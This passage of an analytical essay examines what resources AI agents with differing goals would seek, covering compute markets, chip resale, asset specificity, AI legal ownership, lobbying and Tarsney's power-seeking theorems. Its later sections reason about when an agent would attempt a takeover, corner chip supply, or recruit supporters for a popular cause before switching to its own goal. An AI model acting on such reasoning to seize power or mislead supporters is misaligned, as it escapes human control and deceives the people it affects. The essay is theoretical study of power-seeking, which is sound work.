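Exchanges are nevertheless trying to turn GPU time into a commodity. In August, CME Group (2026) announced futures contracts on the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip and its newer B200. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. Each contract covers 730 hours, or one month's use of one GPU, so at $2.74 an hour it would be worth about $2,000.

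CME planned to launch compute futures on 5 October but could not get approval in time (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). CME's head, Terrence Duffy, complained about the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). By 29 October the CFTC had more than 100 responses to its request for comment, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

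The CFTC's preliminary view was that compute may not yet be fungible, standardised or liquid enough for a normal futures market. Most of the money spent on compute goes through private deals, and a few large participants may have considerable power over prices.

Traders have tried to work around the lack of a standard by setting conversion rates between chips. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a unit equal to one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for an hour, with a preset coefficient for every other chip. But no coefficient is right for every job. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has more and faster memory, and in September it rented for 39% more ($4.56 against $3.28). At that price, it would be a bargain for an agent whose work needs a lot of memory and a waste of money for one whose work doesn't. So two agents that both want compute may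 disagree about how much of it a warehouse contains.

Most of these contracts would also pay out in cash, because computing is difficult to deliver. An agent with a compute future would then have a claim to money and would still need to obtain the chips.

Compute also can't be stored. In *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, 杨 contrasts it with oil and gold, pointing out that an hour in which a GPU sits idle is lost. Someone who will need gold in ten years can buy it today and keep it in a vault. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats computing capacity as a good that can't be stored and that new hardware makes obsolete on a known schedule. An agent that needs most of its compute in year 49 can buy chips in advance, but it can't stockpile the compute itself.

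### How long chips keep their value

New AI chips arrive every 18 to 24 months, so a chip due for delivery in a year could be out of date by then. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) gives this as one obstacle to futures on the chips themselves. Accountants have to estimate how long a chip will be useful, and Friedman notes that Amazon cut its figure from six years to five in February 2025. Buildings last much longer. Microsoft recently raised its estimate for some data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, according to Digital Citizen's *Nvidia A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*.

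A company that bought an H100 at its launch in September 2022 and depreciated it evenly over five years would have valued it at a fifth of its purchase price by September 2026. But that month an H100 rented for 72% as much as an H200 and 49% as much as a B200. This counts against the investor Michael Burry's 2025 argument that big technology companies were overstating their profits by depreciating chips too slowly.

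Resale prices are patchier evidence. Friedman gives $18,000 to $25,000 for an H100 less than a year old and $7,000 to $12,000 for one over two years old, when a new one cost $25,000 to $40,000. The older card was therefore worth about 30% of the new price. IntuitionLabs cites a marketplace estimate of 60 to 70% for the third quarter of 2026, but that figure is unverified and based on asking prices.

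High values for old chips may not last, because newer chips do more work per watt. Where power is scarce, every old chip takes up electricity that a better one could use. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, concludes that an old chip's residual value approaches zero once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns.

The September rents were far above that point. An H100 earned $3.28 an hour and used 7 cents of electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner short of power would have lost more than that by keeping H100s instead of switching to B200s. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts and earned $6.75 an hour per kilowatt of chip power, compared with about $4.70 for the H100, so the owner would have given up about 30% of the possible revenue. That is a reason to replace H100s when B200s are available at a good price, but in 2026 they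 mostly weren't.

This means the 2026 market probably overstates how well chips would keep their value for an agent on the turnpike. Such an agent would be making new chips as fast as everything else, so a shortage of new chips would never force it to keep using old ones. But ageing would also matter less to it, because if its stock of chips doubled every year, those more than four years old would never be more than a sixteenth of the total.

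### What closed factories sell for

Unlike most industrial equipment, chips have an active second-hand market. The classic evidence on industrial equipment comes from *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro 2001), which collected auction records, including each item's price and buyer, from three large aerospace plants that closed in southern California in the 1990s. The equipment sold at low prices. Because the aerospace industry was shrinking for outside reasons, those prices couldn't simply mean that firms were getting rid of bad machines.

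On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Even machine tools, which usually resell well, sold for less than 40 cents. Prices were well below replacement cost even after allowing for age, and the discount was larger for more specialised equipment.

Other aerospace companies bought a larger share of the used equipment than they normally buy of new equipment, which suggests that the machines were worth more to them than to anyone else. This is better evidence of specialisation than low prices alone, which could reflect the cost of moving heavy machines or a hurried sale.

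Kermani and Ma, in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (2023), studied the same question across most of the economy. When a US company reorganises in bankruptcy, it has to estimate what its creditors would get if it sold everything instead. Kermani and Ma collected these estimates for each type of asset and found that fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, would recover 35% of net book value (the purchase price less depreciation) in the average industry. An earlier draft gives 32% or 36% for aerospace manufacturing, depending on how broadly one defines the industry, both close to the auction result.

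An asset is easier to turn to other uses if it is easy to move, lasts a long time and hasn't been heavily customised for its first owner. The working paper *Asset Specificity of Non-Financial Firms* finds that such physical attributes account for around 40% of the variation in asset specificity between industries. GPUs are light and nearly identical, but they don't last long. A grid connection lasts and suits any user, but it can't be moved.

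The method is less informative about a chip like the bitcoin miner's. Keel can sell its mining chips because other companies still mine, so the resale price reflects the chips' value to another miner, not their value in a different use. If every company stopped mining at once, the chips would be worth only their scrap value.

In *Intangible Asset Specificity*, Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026) dispute another of Kermani and Ma's findings, that intangible assets like software, patents and brands recover about as much of their book value as fixed assets do. They argue that this is an artefact, because the estimated sale value includes brands and software that a company developed itself, while the book value leaves them out. Suppose a company bought one brand for $10 million and developed another that has no book value, and each would now sell for $2 million. The measured recovery rate would be 40%,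 although the purchased brand recovers only 20%. An AI agent would probably make most of its own software and model weights, so the recovery rate for intangible assets matters most for it, and is also the least certain.

The faster an economy grows, the less a 65% loss on fixed assets would discourage an agent from leaving conversion until the end. At Binder's central growth rate of 0.56 a year, an economy makes up such a loss in 1.9 years. At 5% a year, it takes 21 years. So an agent in a fast-growing economy could build general equipment and accept the loss, while in an economy like today's it would do better to buy machines suited to its goal at the start.

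These figures also overstate the loss for an agent that keeps its equipment. The agent can always sell a machine, so it would reuse one in its own workshops only if that were worth at least the sale price. It also doesn't need to convert old machines if it can steer new production towards its goal and let the old equipment wear out.

### From most to least reusable

The table ranks the assets. The rank of chips built for a single type of network is a judgement, since it isn't based on resale prices.

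| Asset | Which goals need it | What survives a change of use | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at a given site | All | Nearly everything | Moments, unless stored |
| Site with a grid connection | Those that need a lot of power in one place | Nearly everything, if the new work can come to the site | Decades |
| GPUs | Those that thinking holds back | Most of the value within computing, at volatile prices | A few years |
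| Machine tools | Those that involve making things | Under 40% of replacement cost | Often decades |
| Other industrial equipment | Those that involve making things | Very roughly 30% | Often decades |
| Chips for one type of neural network | Those that use that type | Perhaps nothing if the type changes | A few years |
| Bitcoin-mining chips | Mining | Only scrap | Until better ones make them unprofitable |

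Electricity is the easiest of these resources to turn to other uses, but an agent can hardly stockpile it. An agent that wanted to stay flexible would instead hold power stations and grid-connected sites. In Binder's transition model, utilities were the slowest of the important sectors to expand, which gives agents with quite different goals the same reason to start on these assets early. GPUs could rank above connected sites for an agent that cared more about moving its assets than about keeping them for twenty years.

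## Can money and influence belong to the bundle?

Binder's mix for an automated economy does not include money or influence, but the philosopher John Rawls counted income and the powers of office among the goods that everyone has reason to want. There is a good case that money is neutral between goals, and in one respect the case is stronger than for any stock of equipment, but it depends on markets that an AI agent may not be able to use. The case for influence is weaker, because much of influence consists of having more than somebody else.

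### The farm, the forest and the mine

In *The Theory of Interest*, the economist Irving Fisher (1930) imagined a landowner who could use a piece of land in one of three ways. A farm would bring in $450 a year forever. A forest would bring in nothing for two years, $300 in the third, $400 in the fourth and $500 every year after that. A mine would bring in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it ran out after ten years.

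It might seem that an impatient owner should dig the mine and a patient one should plant the trees. Fisher showed that they should make the same choice if they can both borrow and lend as much as they like at one interest rate. All they need to compare is the present value of each use, the sum that would produce the same payments if they lent it out today. If $y_t$ is the income in year $t$ and $r$ is the interest rate, the present value is

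$$\sum_t \frac{y_t}{(1+r)^t}.$$

At 5% interest, the mine is worth $9,110, the farm $9,000 and the forest $8,820. An owner who wants a steady income should choose the mine, lend out $1,544.50 of the first year's $2,000 and a bit less each year after that, and live on the interest once the mine is empty. This gives $455.50 a year forever, which is more than the farm pays. An owner who prefers the forest's pattern of payments can also do better with the mine, getting $310, $413 and then $516 a year instead of $300, $400 and $500.

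Suppose the paperclip agent has a deadline one year away, the proof agent has fifty years, and each owns such a piece of land. The paperclip agent can sell the land as a mine on the first day and have about $9,565 by its deadline. Land set aside for forest would have given it $9,261, even though no tree had grown. The proof agent can lend out everything it earns from the mine and finish with about $104,000, against $101,000 from the forest. Both agents end up with 3.3% more money from the mine.

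Hirshleifer (1958), in *On the Theory of Optimal Investment Decision*, turned this into a two-stage choice. The owner of a firm picks the investment with the highest present value, then borrows or lends to have money when they want it. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* explains that under this result, known as the Fisher separation theorem, the best investment doesn't depend on the owner's preferences or on how the owner finances it.

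Unlike turnpike theorems, this result doesn't need a long horizon, as the two-good economy shows. An agent with one unit of energy equipment, two of computing equipment and only one period left can make 2 paperclips or 4 proofs. Suppose it can trade the two kinds of equipment one for one, which is their ratio at the supporting prices. The paperclip agent swaps 1.5 units of computing equipment for energy equipment and makes 5 paperclips. The proof agent swaps half a unit of energy equipment for computing equipment and makes 5 proofs. Five is the maximum for both, and they reach it without planning ahead because trade lets them convert one kind of equipment into the other without loss.

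But the agents agree only about a single number, their wealth, and not about a mix of resources, because there is no longer a best mix. If nothing is uncertain and every asset earns 5%, the proof agent can keep its wealth in mines, farmland or loans and do equally well. It should only avoid holding a lot of cash, which earns nothing. So an observer who knew that Fisher's conditions held could predict that both agents would take the most profitable opportunities open to them, but not what either would own a year later.

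### Where the theorem fails

Fisher assumed that each person is too small a part of the market to affect the interest rate. The best use of the land depends on that rate. At 4.5% it is the farm, and at 4% it is the forest, which has a present value of $11,300 against $9,450 for the mine. Suppose a patient agent owned so many mines that lending out the proceeds pushed the rate down from 5% to 4%. It would then do better to plant trees on some of the land. An impatient agent of the same size would borrow, which would push the rate up, and would keep digging. The investments of agents this large would therefore depend on their preferences.

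Fisher also pointed out that society as a whole can't borrow or lend, because there is nobody outside it to trade with. The planner in turnpike theory can't either. So a very small agent has Fisher's reason to invest as others would, and an agent that runs the whole economy has the turnpike reason if its deadline is distant. An agent that owns a fifth of the economy can't rely fully on either reason.

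Size can also set a company's owners against each other. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of a General Motors shareholder who buys cars and may prefer low prices to high profits. Suppose the paperclip agent and the proof agent each own a tenth of a chip company. The company can sell 100 chips at a profit of $10 each, or cut the price by $5 and sell 180 chips at a profit of $5 each. Each agent's share of the profit is $10 larger at the high price. The paperclip agent buys no chips, so it votes for the high price. The proof agent wants 20 chips and would save $100 at the low price, so it votes for that.

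Wealth also can't buy things that nobody sells. If no one else grows the orchid agent's species, the agent can't buy a bed of it at any price. Partial gaps in the market also matter. Until regulators approve CME's compute futures, an agent that will need a lot of compute in 2028 can't easily fix the price now. It could instead own chips or part of a data centre, which gain value when compute becomes expensive. The paperclip agent doesn't need that protection. This is an example of why, as economists have long known and Hart and Zingales repeat, shareholders will disagree about what a firm should do when some markets for uncertain future events are missing.

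A difficulty remains when earning money harms what the agent wants. Hart and Zingales were answering the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good causes to their shareholders. They accept this for charity, because a dollar from the shareholder does as much good as a dollar from the company, but not when the profit and the damage come from the same act and no one can cheaply undo the damage afterwards. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines for guns. A shareholder who worries about mass killings may do less good by spending the dividends on gun control than Walmart would by not selling the magazines.

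In their model, a company can use a dirty method that earns $\pi_d$ and does damage $d$, or a clean one that earns $\pi_c$ and does none. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 votes for the clean method if

$$\pi_c>\pi_d-\lambda d .$$

If the dirty method earns $100 and does $50 of damage, and the clean one earns $70, anyone with a $\lambda$ above 0.6 votes for the clean one. An agent that wants only paperclips has a $\lambda$ of zero and votes for the dirty one. But if somebody could repair the damage for $20, even a shareholder with a $\lambda$ of 1 should vote for the dirty method, spend $20 of the extra $30 on the repair and keep the other $10.

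This changes the earlier case of the agent that cares about the climate. At Binder's growth rates for emergency use, an economy running on fossil fuels would be about thirty times as large after ten years as one running on solar panels. An agent that cared only about the state of the climate at the end of its plan might burn coal, get rich and then pay to remove the carbon. But it would have far more carbon to remove, and it couldn't bring back a species that had died out in the meantime. Whether it should choose the faster growth therefore depends on how reversible the damage is.

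Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders count damage only when they feel responsible for it, which may not be true of AI agents. Such shareholders will pay full price for shares in a polluting company if they had no say in its decision to pollute. This is plausible for people, but an agent that wanted a clean river for its own sake would count the damage whoever caused it, and would have a reason to buy enough shares to change the company's policy. Some human investors behave a little like this. *The New Corporate Governance* describes a dramatic rise in shareholders pressing companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes for actions that may lower the company's market value.

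### What AI agents can own and spend

Fisher's landowner can prove that they own the land and use it as security for a loan, but AI agents can't do either. According to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as legal persons that can own or transfer assets. The money an agent spends belongs to a person or company. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), an agent also can't use ordinary financial services or make binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor it. Setting up a company for the agent doesn't solve this, because the company still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

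Idaho denied legal personhood to AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and several other state legislatures were considering similar bills in June. One in the Missouri House of Representatives would also bar AI systems from holding title to any property, including financial accounts, and from serving as company directors.

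There are also arguments for letting AI systems own resources. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) discusses giving them the kind of personhood that companies have, which would let them own property and sign contracts. One benefit might be a more dependable way to reward good behaviour. In a pilot scheme, the organisers donated to a charity of Claude's "choosing" because Anthropic's model had no assets of its own. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues for penalties on the grounds that an agent needs money, compute or other resources to pursue its goals, so a judge who could take them away would have some leverage over it. This argument relies on the weak form of instrumental convergence. Penalties would work on any agent that finds more resources useful, whatever mix it wants, but would have little effect on an agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips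 and which had already made them.

AI agents can spend money much more easily than they can own it. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's agents would be able to pay with Visa. Users would set spending caps, choose which merchants to allow and decide which purchases need their approval. The companies said that coding agents might eventually buy compute this way, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Visa ties the card details to one particular agent (The Next Web, *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*). By October, Mastercard had a product called Pay for Machines, and its head of product called the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point" (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents are shopping like never before*).

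All of this gives agents an allowance. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that this is the right approach, and that the first mistake is to assume agents will need money of their own. Even allowances are legally uncertain. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June meeting of specialists, where participants noted that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. One question was what should happen if a customer sets a limit of £200 and the agent finds the right product for £202.

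Agents can also pay without a bank or a card. The most widely used method is x402, a protocol that makes payment part of a web request. A program requests something from a server, such as a page of data, and the server replies with a price. The program repeats the request with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain. Nearly all payments are in USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar.

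*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) counts $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, about 26 cents each. Hodge removed roughly half of that money by excluding addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million, or $150,000 to $1.9 million, seemed to come from agents. The range is wide because an ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent, and Hodge's test may miss agents that keep paying one service the same price.

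An AI agent that has the cryptographic key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it independently, without anyone's permission or legal title. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and has no identifiable owner. Such a system would have money in every practical sense, but it couldn't sue a supplier that cheated it, and Circle, the company that issues USDC, can freeze USDC at any address.

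An AI agent would also have trouble borrowing, and Fisher knew that his theorem depends on it. An owner whose whole wealth was young forest and who couldn't borrow against it would have to "starve or give up some of his holdings". Suppose our two agents can't borrow, lend or sell their land, and can only save what it brings in. The paperclip agent, which has one year, gets $2,000 from the mine, $450 from the farm and nothing from the forest. The proof agent, which has fifty years, gets $11,000 from the mine, $22,500 from the farm and $23,700 from the forest. On the first day, the paperclip agent should now choose the mine and the proof agent should choose the forest. Money is therefore less neutral for AI agents without secure ownership or access to loans than it is for a company, and equipment that they physically control may be worth more to them than its market price.

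### Control, authority and persuasion

Influence is the ability to change what people and organisations do, and its forms behave differently when an agent changes its purpose. A majority shareholder *controls* a company and can order it to stop making paperclips and work on proofs, keeping the votes even if some staff leave. An agent with a company card has *authority* granted by somebody else, usually for a purpose. The Clifford Chance notes contrast "if I board a train, pay for it" with "find me the best price", which leaves the agent much more discretion. Neither instruction would let the agent buy a wire mill, and the person who granted the authority can withdraw it.

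*Persuasion* does not require an office or title. The skill is general, since an agent that writes convincingly about steel tariffs can probably write convincingly about research grants. But the results are specific to one goal, since convincing people to support steel tariffs does not help the agent get research grants.

Much influence is positional, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than others. Doubling every shareholder's votes doesn't change who controls a company, whereas doubling everyone's steel lets everyone build more. But some kinds of influence can grow for everyone at once. If the paperclip agent and the proof agent both become known for keeping promises, each can make deals that nobody would have offered it before. Similarly, a manager who authorises an agent to place orders can still place them.

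The positional part of money and influence doesn't fit in a production matrix, where doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. If two agents want opposite decisions from a government, and each one's chance of getting its way equals its share of the money they spend on lobbying, then doubling both agents' spending leaves their chances the same. Shares always add up to one, so they can't all grow along with everything else on the turnpike. Input-output tables record what companies spend on advertising and public relations, but not how much influence that spending brings.

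The contest can be worked out exactly. Let the decision be worth $V$ dollars to each agent, and let them spend $m_1$ and $m_2$. Each should spend more until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar, which for agent 1 means

$$\frac{V\,m_2}{(m_1+m_2)^2}=1 .$$

The same condition holds for agent 2, and together they give $m_1=m_2=V/4$. If the decision is worth $100 million to each, they each spend $25 million and win half the time, as if each had spent a dollar. If it is worth only $25 million to the second agent, the first should spend $16 million and the second $4 million. The first agent's goal and resources are the same in both cases, yet its best spending falls by more than a third because its opponent cares less. An observer needs to know only the technology for stocks on the turnpike, but would need to know who opposes the agent and how strongly for influence.

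### Two networks and one primary

The 2026 US elections included a fight of this kind between AI companies' backers. Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president and investors, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules. Public First began a few months later to counter it and supports stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both are networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

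The AI super PAC networks spent most heavily on the Democratic primary for one New York congressional seat, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which was over two-fifths of what the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

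So much of the money went on cancelling out other money, and neither side clearly got what it paid for. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost the seat, and the winner may not agree with the other side either. This doesn't show that the spending had no effect, since nobody knows how Bores would have done without it. OpenAI and Anthropic want very similar equipment, namely chips, power and data centres, and it would have been hard to guess from those purchases alone that people at the two companies would fund opposite sides in the same primary.

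Money can serve many goals until someone gives it to a political network, which ties it to a cause. Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and they would presumably stop giving if it campaigned for stricter state laws. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Supporters' loyalty also serves one goal, and it can take years to grow, so an agent can't produce it in the last period even with a great deal of equipment.

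An agent could try to get round this by recruiting supporters for a popular cause and switching to its own goal at the end. But it would have to keep putting resources into the popular cause until then, and it would lose many supporters when it switched. A reputation for reliability is better to build early, because it would survive a change of goal that the agent had been open about. Money can't easily replace supporters or reputation. Leading the Future and its allies later spent $4.8 million on the Senate race in South Carolina, and its candidate lost there too. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so the companies' wealth didn't win them public permission even for general-purpose equipment.

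### If one agent controlled nearly everything

One reply is that this applies only to modest influence. An agent that controlled nearly every company, army and government could get paperclips or proofs whenever it wanted, and it would hardly matter whether it had gained that control through votes, force or persuasion. Tarsney, too, thinks that predictions of power-seeking are most informative for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

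The reply is right about what agents with most goals would ultimately seek, but agents with different goals might pursue it differently. The proof agent might try to corner the supply of chips, because it could use the chips even if the attempt failed, while the paperclip agent would rather be left with steelworks. The more likely failure is, the more each agent should care about what it would have left.

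Not every agent would try to take over. Suppose an agent can either get 10 units of resources for certain by trading peacefully or attempt a takeover, with a 5% chance of 1,000 units and a 95% chance of nothing. An agent that values every unit equally should attempt the takeover, since it yields 50 units on average, but an agent that needs only 10 units should trade. Because only one agent can succeed, each agent's chance of success is also lower when others try.

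A few goals would be impossible to achieve by taking control. For example, an agent that wanted people to govern themselves would defeat its purpose by taking over their governments. For other agents, control would solve only part of the problem. An agent that directed the whole economy would still need to decide how many power stations to build for each chip factory.

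## Can resources be ranked without knowing the goal?

So far, we have needed to know either the agent's goal or the economy's production recipes to work out what the paperclip agent or the proof agent would want to own. Suppose an observer knows neither and sees an agent choosing between two companies, one with more chips and the other with more steelworks. Tarsney asks when such an observer could still predict the choice using only standard decision theory. For some pairs of positions, the same ranking holds for almost any goal, but many pairs have no such ranking.

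### What an agent can bring about

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree in which the agent chooses the branch at some points and chance picks it at others. Every path ends in one outcome from a finite list of at least three. A plan covering every choice gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. A position in the tree therefore gives the agent a set of lotteries, one for each plan it could still follow, and the wider this set is, the more power the agent has.

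Suppose the possible outcomes are a world rich in paperclips, one rich in proofs and one rich in orchids. An agent with a small factory can aim for any of them, with a 60% chance of getting it and a 20% chance of getting each of the other two. It can also pick among these plans at random, with any probabilities it chooses. A large factory raises the chance of success to 80% and lowers the chance of each other outcome to 10%.

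The agent's final goal is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest average utility. An observer who knows nothing about the goal can treat the utility function as random. Tarsney sets three conditions on its probability distribution rather than choosing a specific one. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must give an equally likely utility function. No region of possible utility functions may have probability zero. The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero.

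A ranking of positions can then predict choices with three degrees of strength. It is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

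### Four ways to have more power

The simplest ranking is by inclusion, which places one position above another if the agent could get all the same lotteries from it and some others too. Suppose one company can guarantee paperclips or proofs, and another can guarantee paperclips, proofs or orchids. If agents are random and none likes two outcomes equally, a third of them like orchids best and choose the second company. The others have no reason to prefer either company and toss a coin, so the second company is chosen two-thirds of the time. Tarsney proves that ranking by inclusion is always strictly convergent, but not absolutely.

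Ranking by interiority is more demanding. Every lottery from the lower position must lie inside the higher position's set, with room to spare in every direction. The large factory beats the small one in this sense. If $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are an agent's utilities for the three outcomes and $M$ is the largest of them, the larger factory improves its prospects by

$$0.1\,\big[(M-u_1)+(M-u_2)+(M-u_3)\big],$$

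which is positive unless the agent likes all the outcomes equally. Tarsney's second proposition is that interiority is absolutely convergent. Whatever lottery an agent would choose from the lower position, the higher one leaves room to shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

This proposition would make all-purpose resources attractive to almost every agent. If more money, energy or compute improved an agent's chances at whatever it tried, interiority would rank the position with more above the position with less. Tarsney warns that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". For example, extra equipment did not help the orchid agent that had no cloning laboratory. Most real choices also involve giving something up, since money spent on chips can't buy steel. Tarsney therefore expects that inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank an agent's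 actual options.

Even absolute convergence gives only the direction of an agent's preference, not its strength. Suppose trying to get the large factory carries a risk of ending up with the worst outcome. For an agent that cares about only one of the three outcomes, success would raise expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8, so it should accept a risk of up to 25%. For an agent that likes two of them equally and has no use for the third, success would raise expected utility from 0.8 to 0.9, so it should accept only 11%. The proportions in a bundle depend on how much of one thing an agent would give up for another, and these two agents would accept different risks for the same upgrade.

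Tarsney's other two rankings don't depend on which outcomes are which. An observer who knows nothing about the goal has no reason to rank a company that can guarantee paperclips above or below one that can guarantee orchids. Under permuted inclusion, one position beats another if its set would contain the other's once the outcomes' names were swapped.

This ranking is only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, one option is a single lottery with a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, 1/3 of the second and 1/6 of the third. The other option offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the pair gives more power. But every agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the single lottery, and every agent with the opposite preference takes the pair, so a random agent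 is equally likely to take either option.

Permuted interiority, which also requires room to spare, is strictly convergent. Suppose one company can produce any lottery in which orchids have at most a 20% chance, while another can produce only one lottery, with an 80% chance of orchids and 10% each of paperclips and proofs. Every agent that doesn't like orchids best chooses the first company, which can guarantee the agent's favourite. Some agents that like orchids best but like paperclips almost as much also choose the first. More than two-thirds of random agents therefore choose the first company, but an agent that cares only about orchids still chooses the second.

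### Why the ranking has gaps

Tarsney's fifth proposition is that no complete ranking, meaning one that lets an observer compare any two positions, can be weakly convergent and also strictly convergent wherever it puts one position above another. The proof uses a choice between two positions, which we can call Removal and Boost.

With Removal, the agent removes one outcome of its choice, and the other two each have a 1/2 chance. With Boost, it raises one outcome of its choice to a 3/5 chance, and the other two each have a 1/5 chance. The agent's favourite outcome has a utility of 1, its least favourite 0, and the middle one $m$. The agent removes the worst outcome or boosts the best one, so Removal is worth $(1+m)/2$ and Boost is worth $3/5+m/5$. Removal is better if $m$ is above 1/3.

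| Agent | $m$ | Removal | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to please | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Indifferent between the two | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Easy to please | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In Tarsney's terms, an easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes almost as good as the best and mainly wants protection against a few bad ones. A hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes almost as bad as the worst and mainly wants a better chance of the few it likes. Tarsney's three conditions don't determine how common each type is. Nearly every random agent picks Removal under some distributions that meet the conditions, and Boost under others. Any complete ranking of the two options, even a tie, would therefore be wrong under some permitted distribution.

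For example, one could score a position by finding the highest probability the agent could give each event (a set of outcomes), then averaging over all events. Removal scores higher than Boost, 0.69 to 0.65, but a population of mostly hard-to-please agents would choose Boost.

Among real resources, backups and guards are a little like Removal because they protect against the worst results, while a better factory is more like Boost. To predict which an unknown agent would buy first, an observer would need to know how easily the agent is satisfied, and that is a fact about its goal.

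The observer can close the gaps by assuming more. If each utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, then $m$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so exactly two-thirds of agents pick Removal. But then the observer needs a reason to think that the agent's goal came from that distribution.

### Near-absolute power

The gaps matter less for agents with absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so it can choose any possible lottery, and no other position would let it do better. Tarsney points out that preferences change smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. If future AI agents have a good chance of gaining such power, an observer can predict that most of them will be tempted to seek it, whatever their goals.

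How tempted agents are to seek power still depends on their goals. The agent that needed only 10 units of resources, for example, had no reason to attempt a takeover. Tarsney allows for this by excluding agents whose prospects are already very good or that would have to give up a great deal for power. Tarsney also thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't get anything like absolute power.

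Power in this sense isn't always positional. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings at the same time. Power becomes at least partly positional when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell found an exact way to rank information without knowing the goal. He compared experiments, meaning sources of evidence whose results depend on the true state of the world. He proved that one experiment is at least as valuable as another to every decision-maker, whatever their aims and prior beliefs, exactly when someone with the first experiment's results could imitate the second by adding random noise.

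We can write an experiment as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each result, whose entries are the probabilities of each result in each state. Then $Q$ is a garbled version of $P$ if

$$Q=P\,G$$

for some matrix $G$ whose entries are not negative and whose rows each add up to 1. The rows of $G$ describe the noise.

Suppose two tests check whether a site contains ore. Test A is right 90% of the time and test B is right 70% of the time, whether or not there is ore. Randomly reversing A's result a quarter of the time makes it exactly as accurate as B, since $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.7$. So if both tests are free, no agent has a reason to prefer B.

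Test C never reports ore where there is none, but it misses half of all deposits. Neither A nor C is a garbled version of the other, because adding noise to A can't remove its false alarms and adding noise to C can't recover the deposits it missed.

Agents should therefore rank A and C differently depending on what they gain or lose by digging. If an agent gains 1 from digging up ore and loses 1 from a dry hole, A is worth 0.40 to it and C only 0.25. If it loses 20 from a dry hole, digging after a positive result from A loses more than it gains on average, so A is worth nothing to it. C is still worth 0.25, because its positive results are always right.

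Blackwell's theorem covers every decision-maker, and Tarsney's ranking by inclusion is equally exact in one respect. The proof of the first proposition shows that if a lottery is available from one position but not from another, some utility function would make an agent prefer the position that offers it. So one position includes another only when no agent would be worse off in the first. Both rankings hold for every agent, but they leave most pairs unranked.

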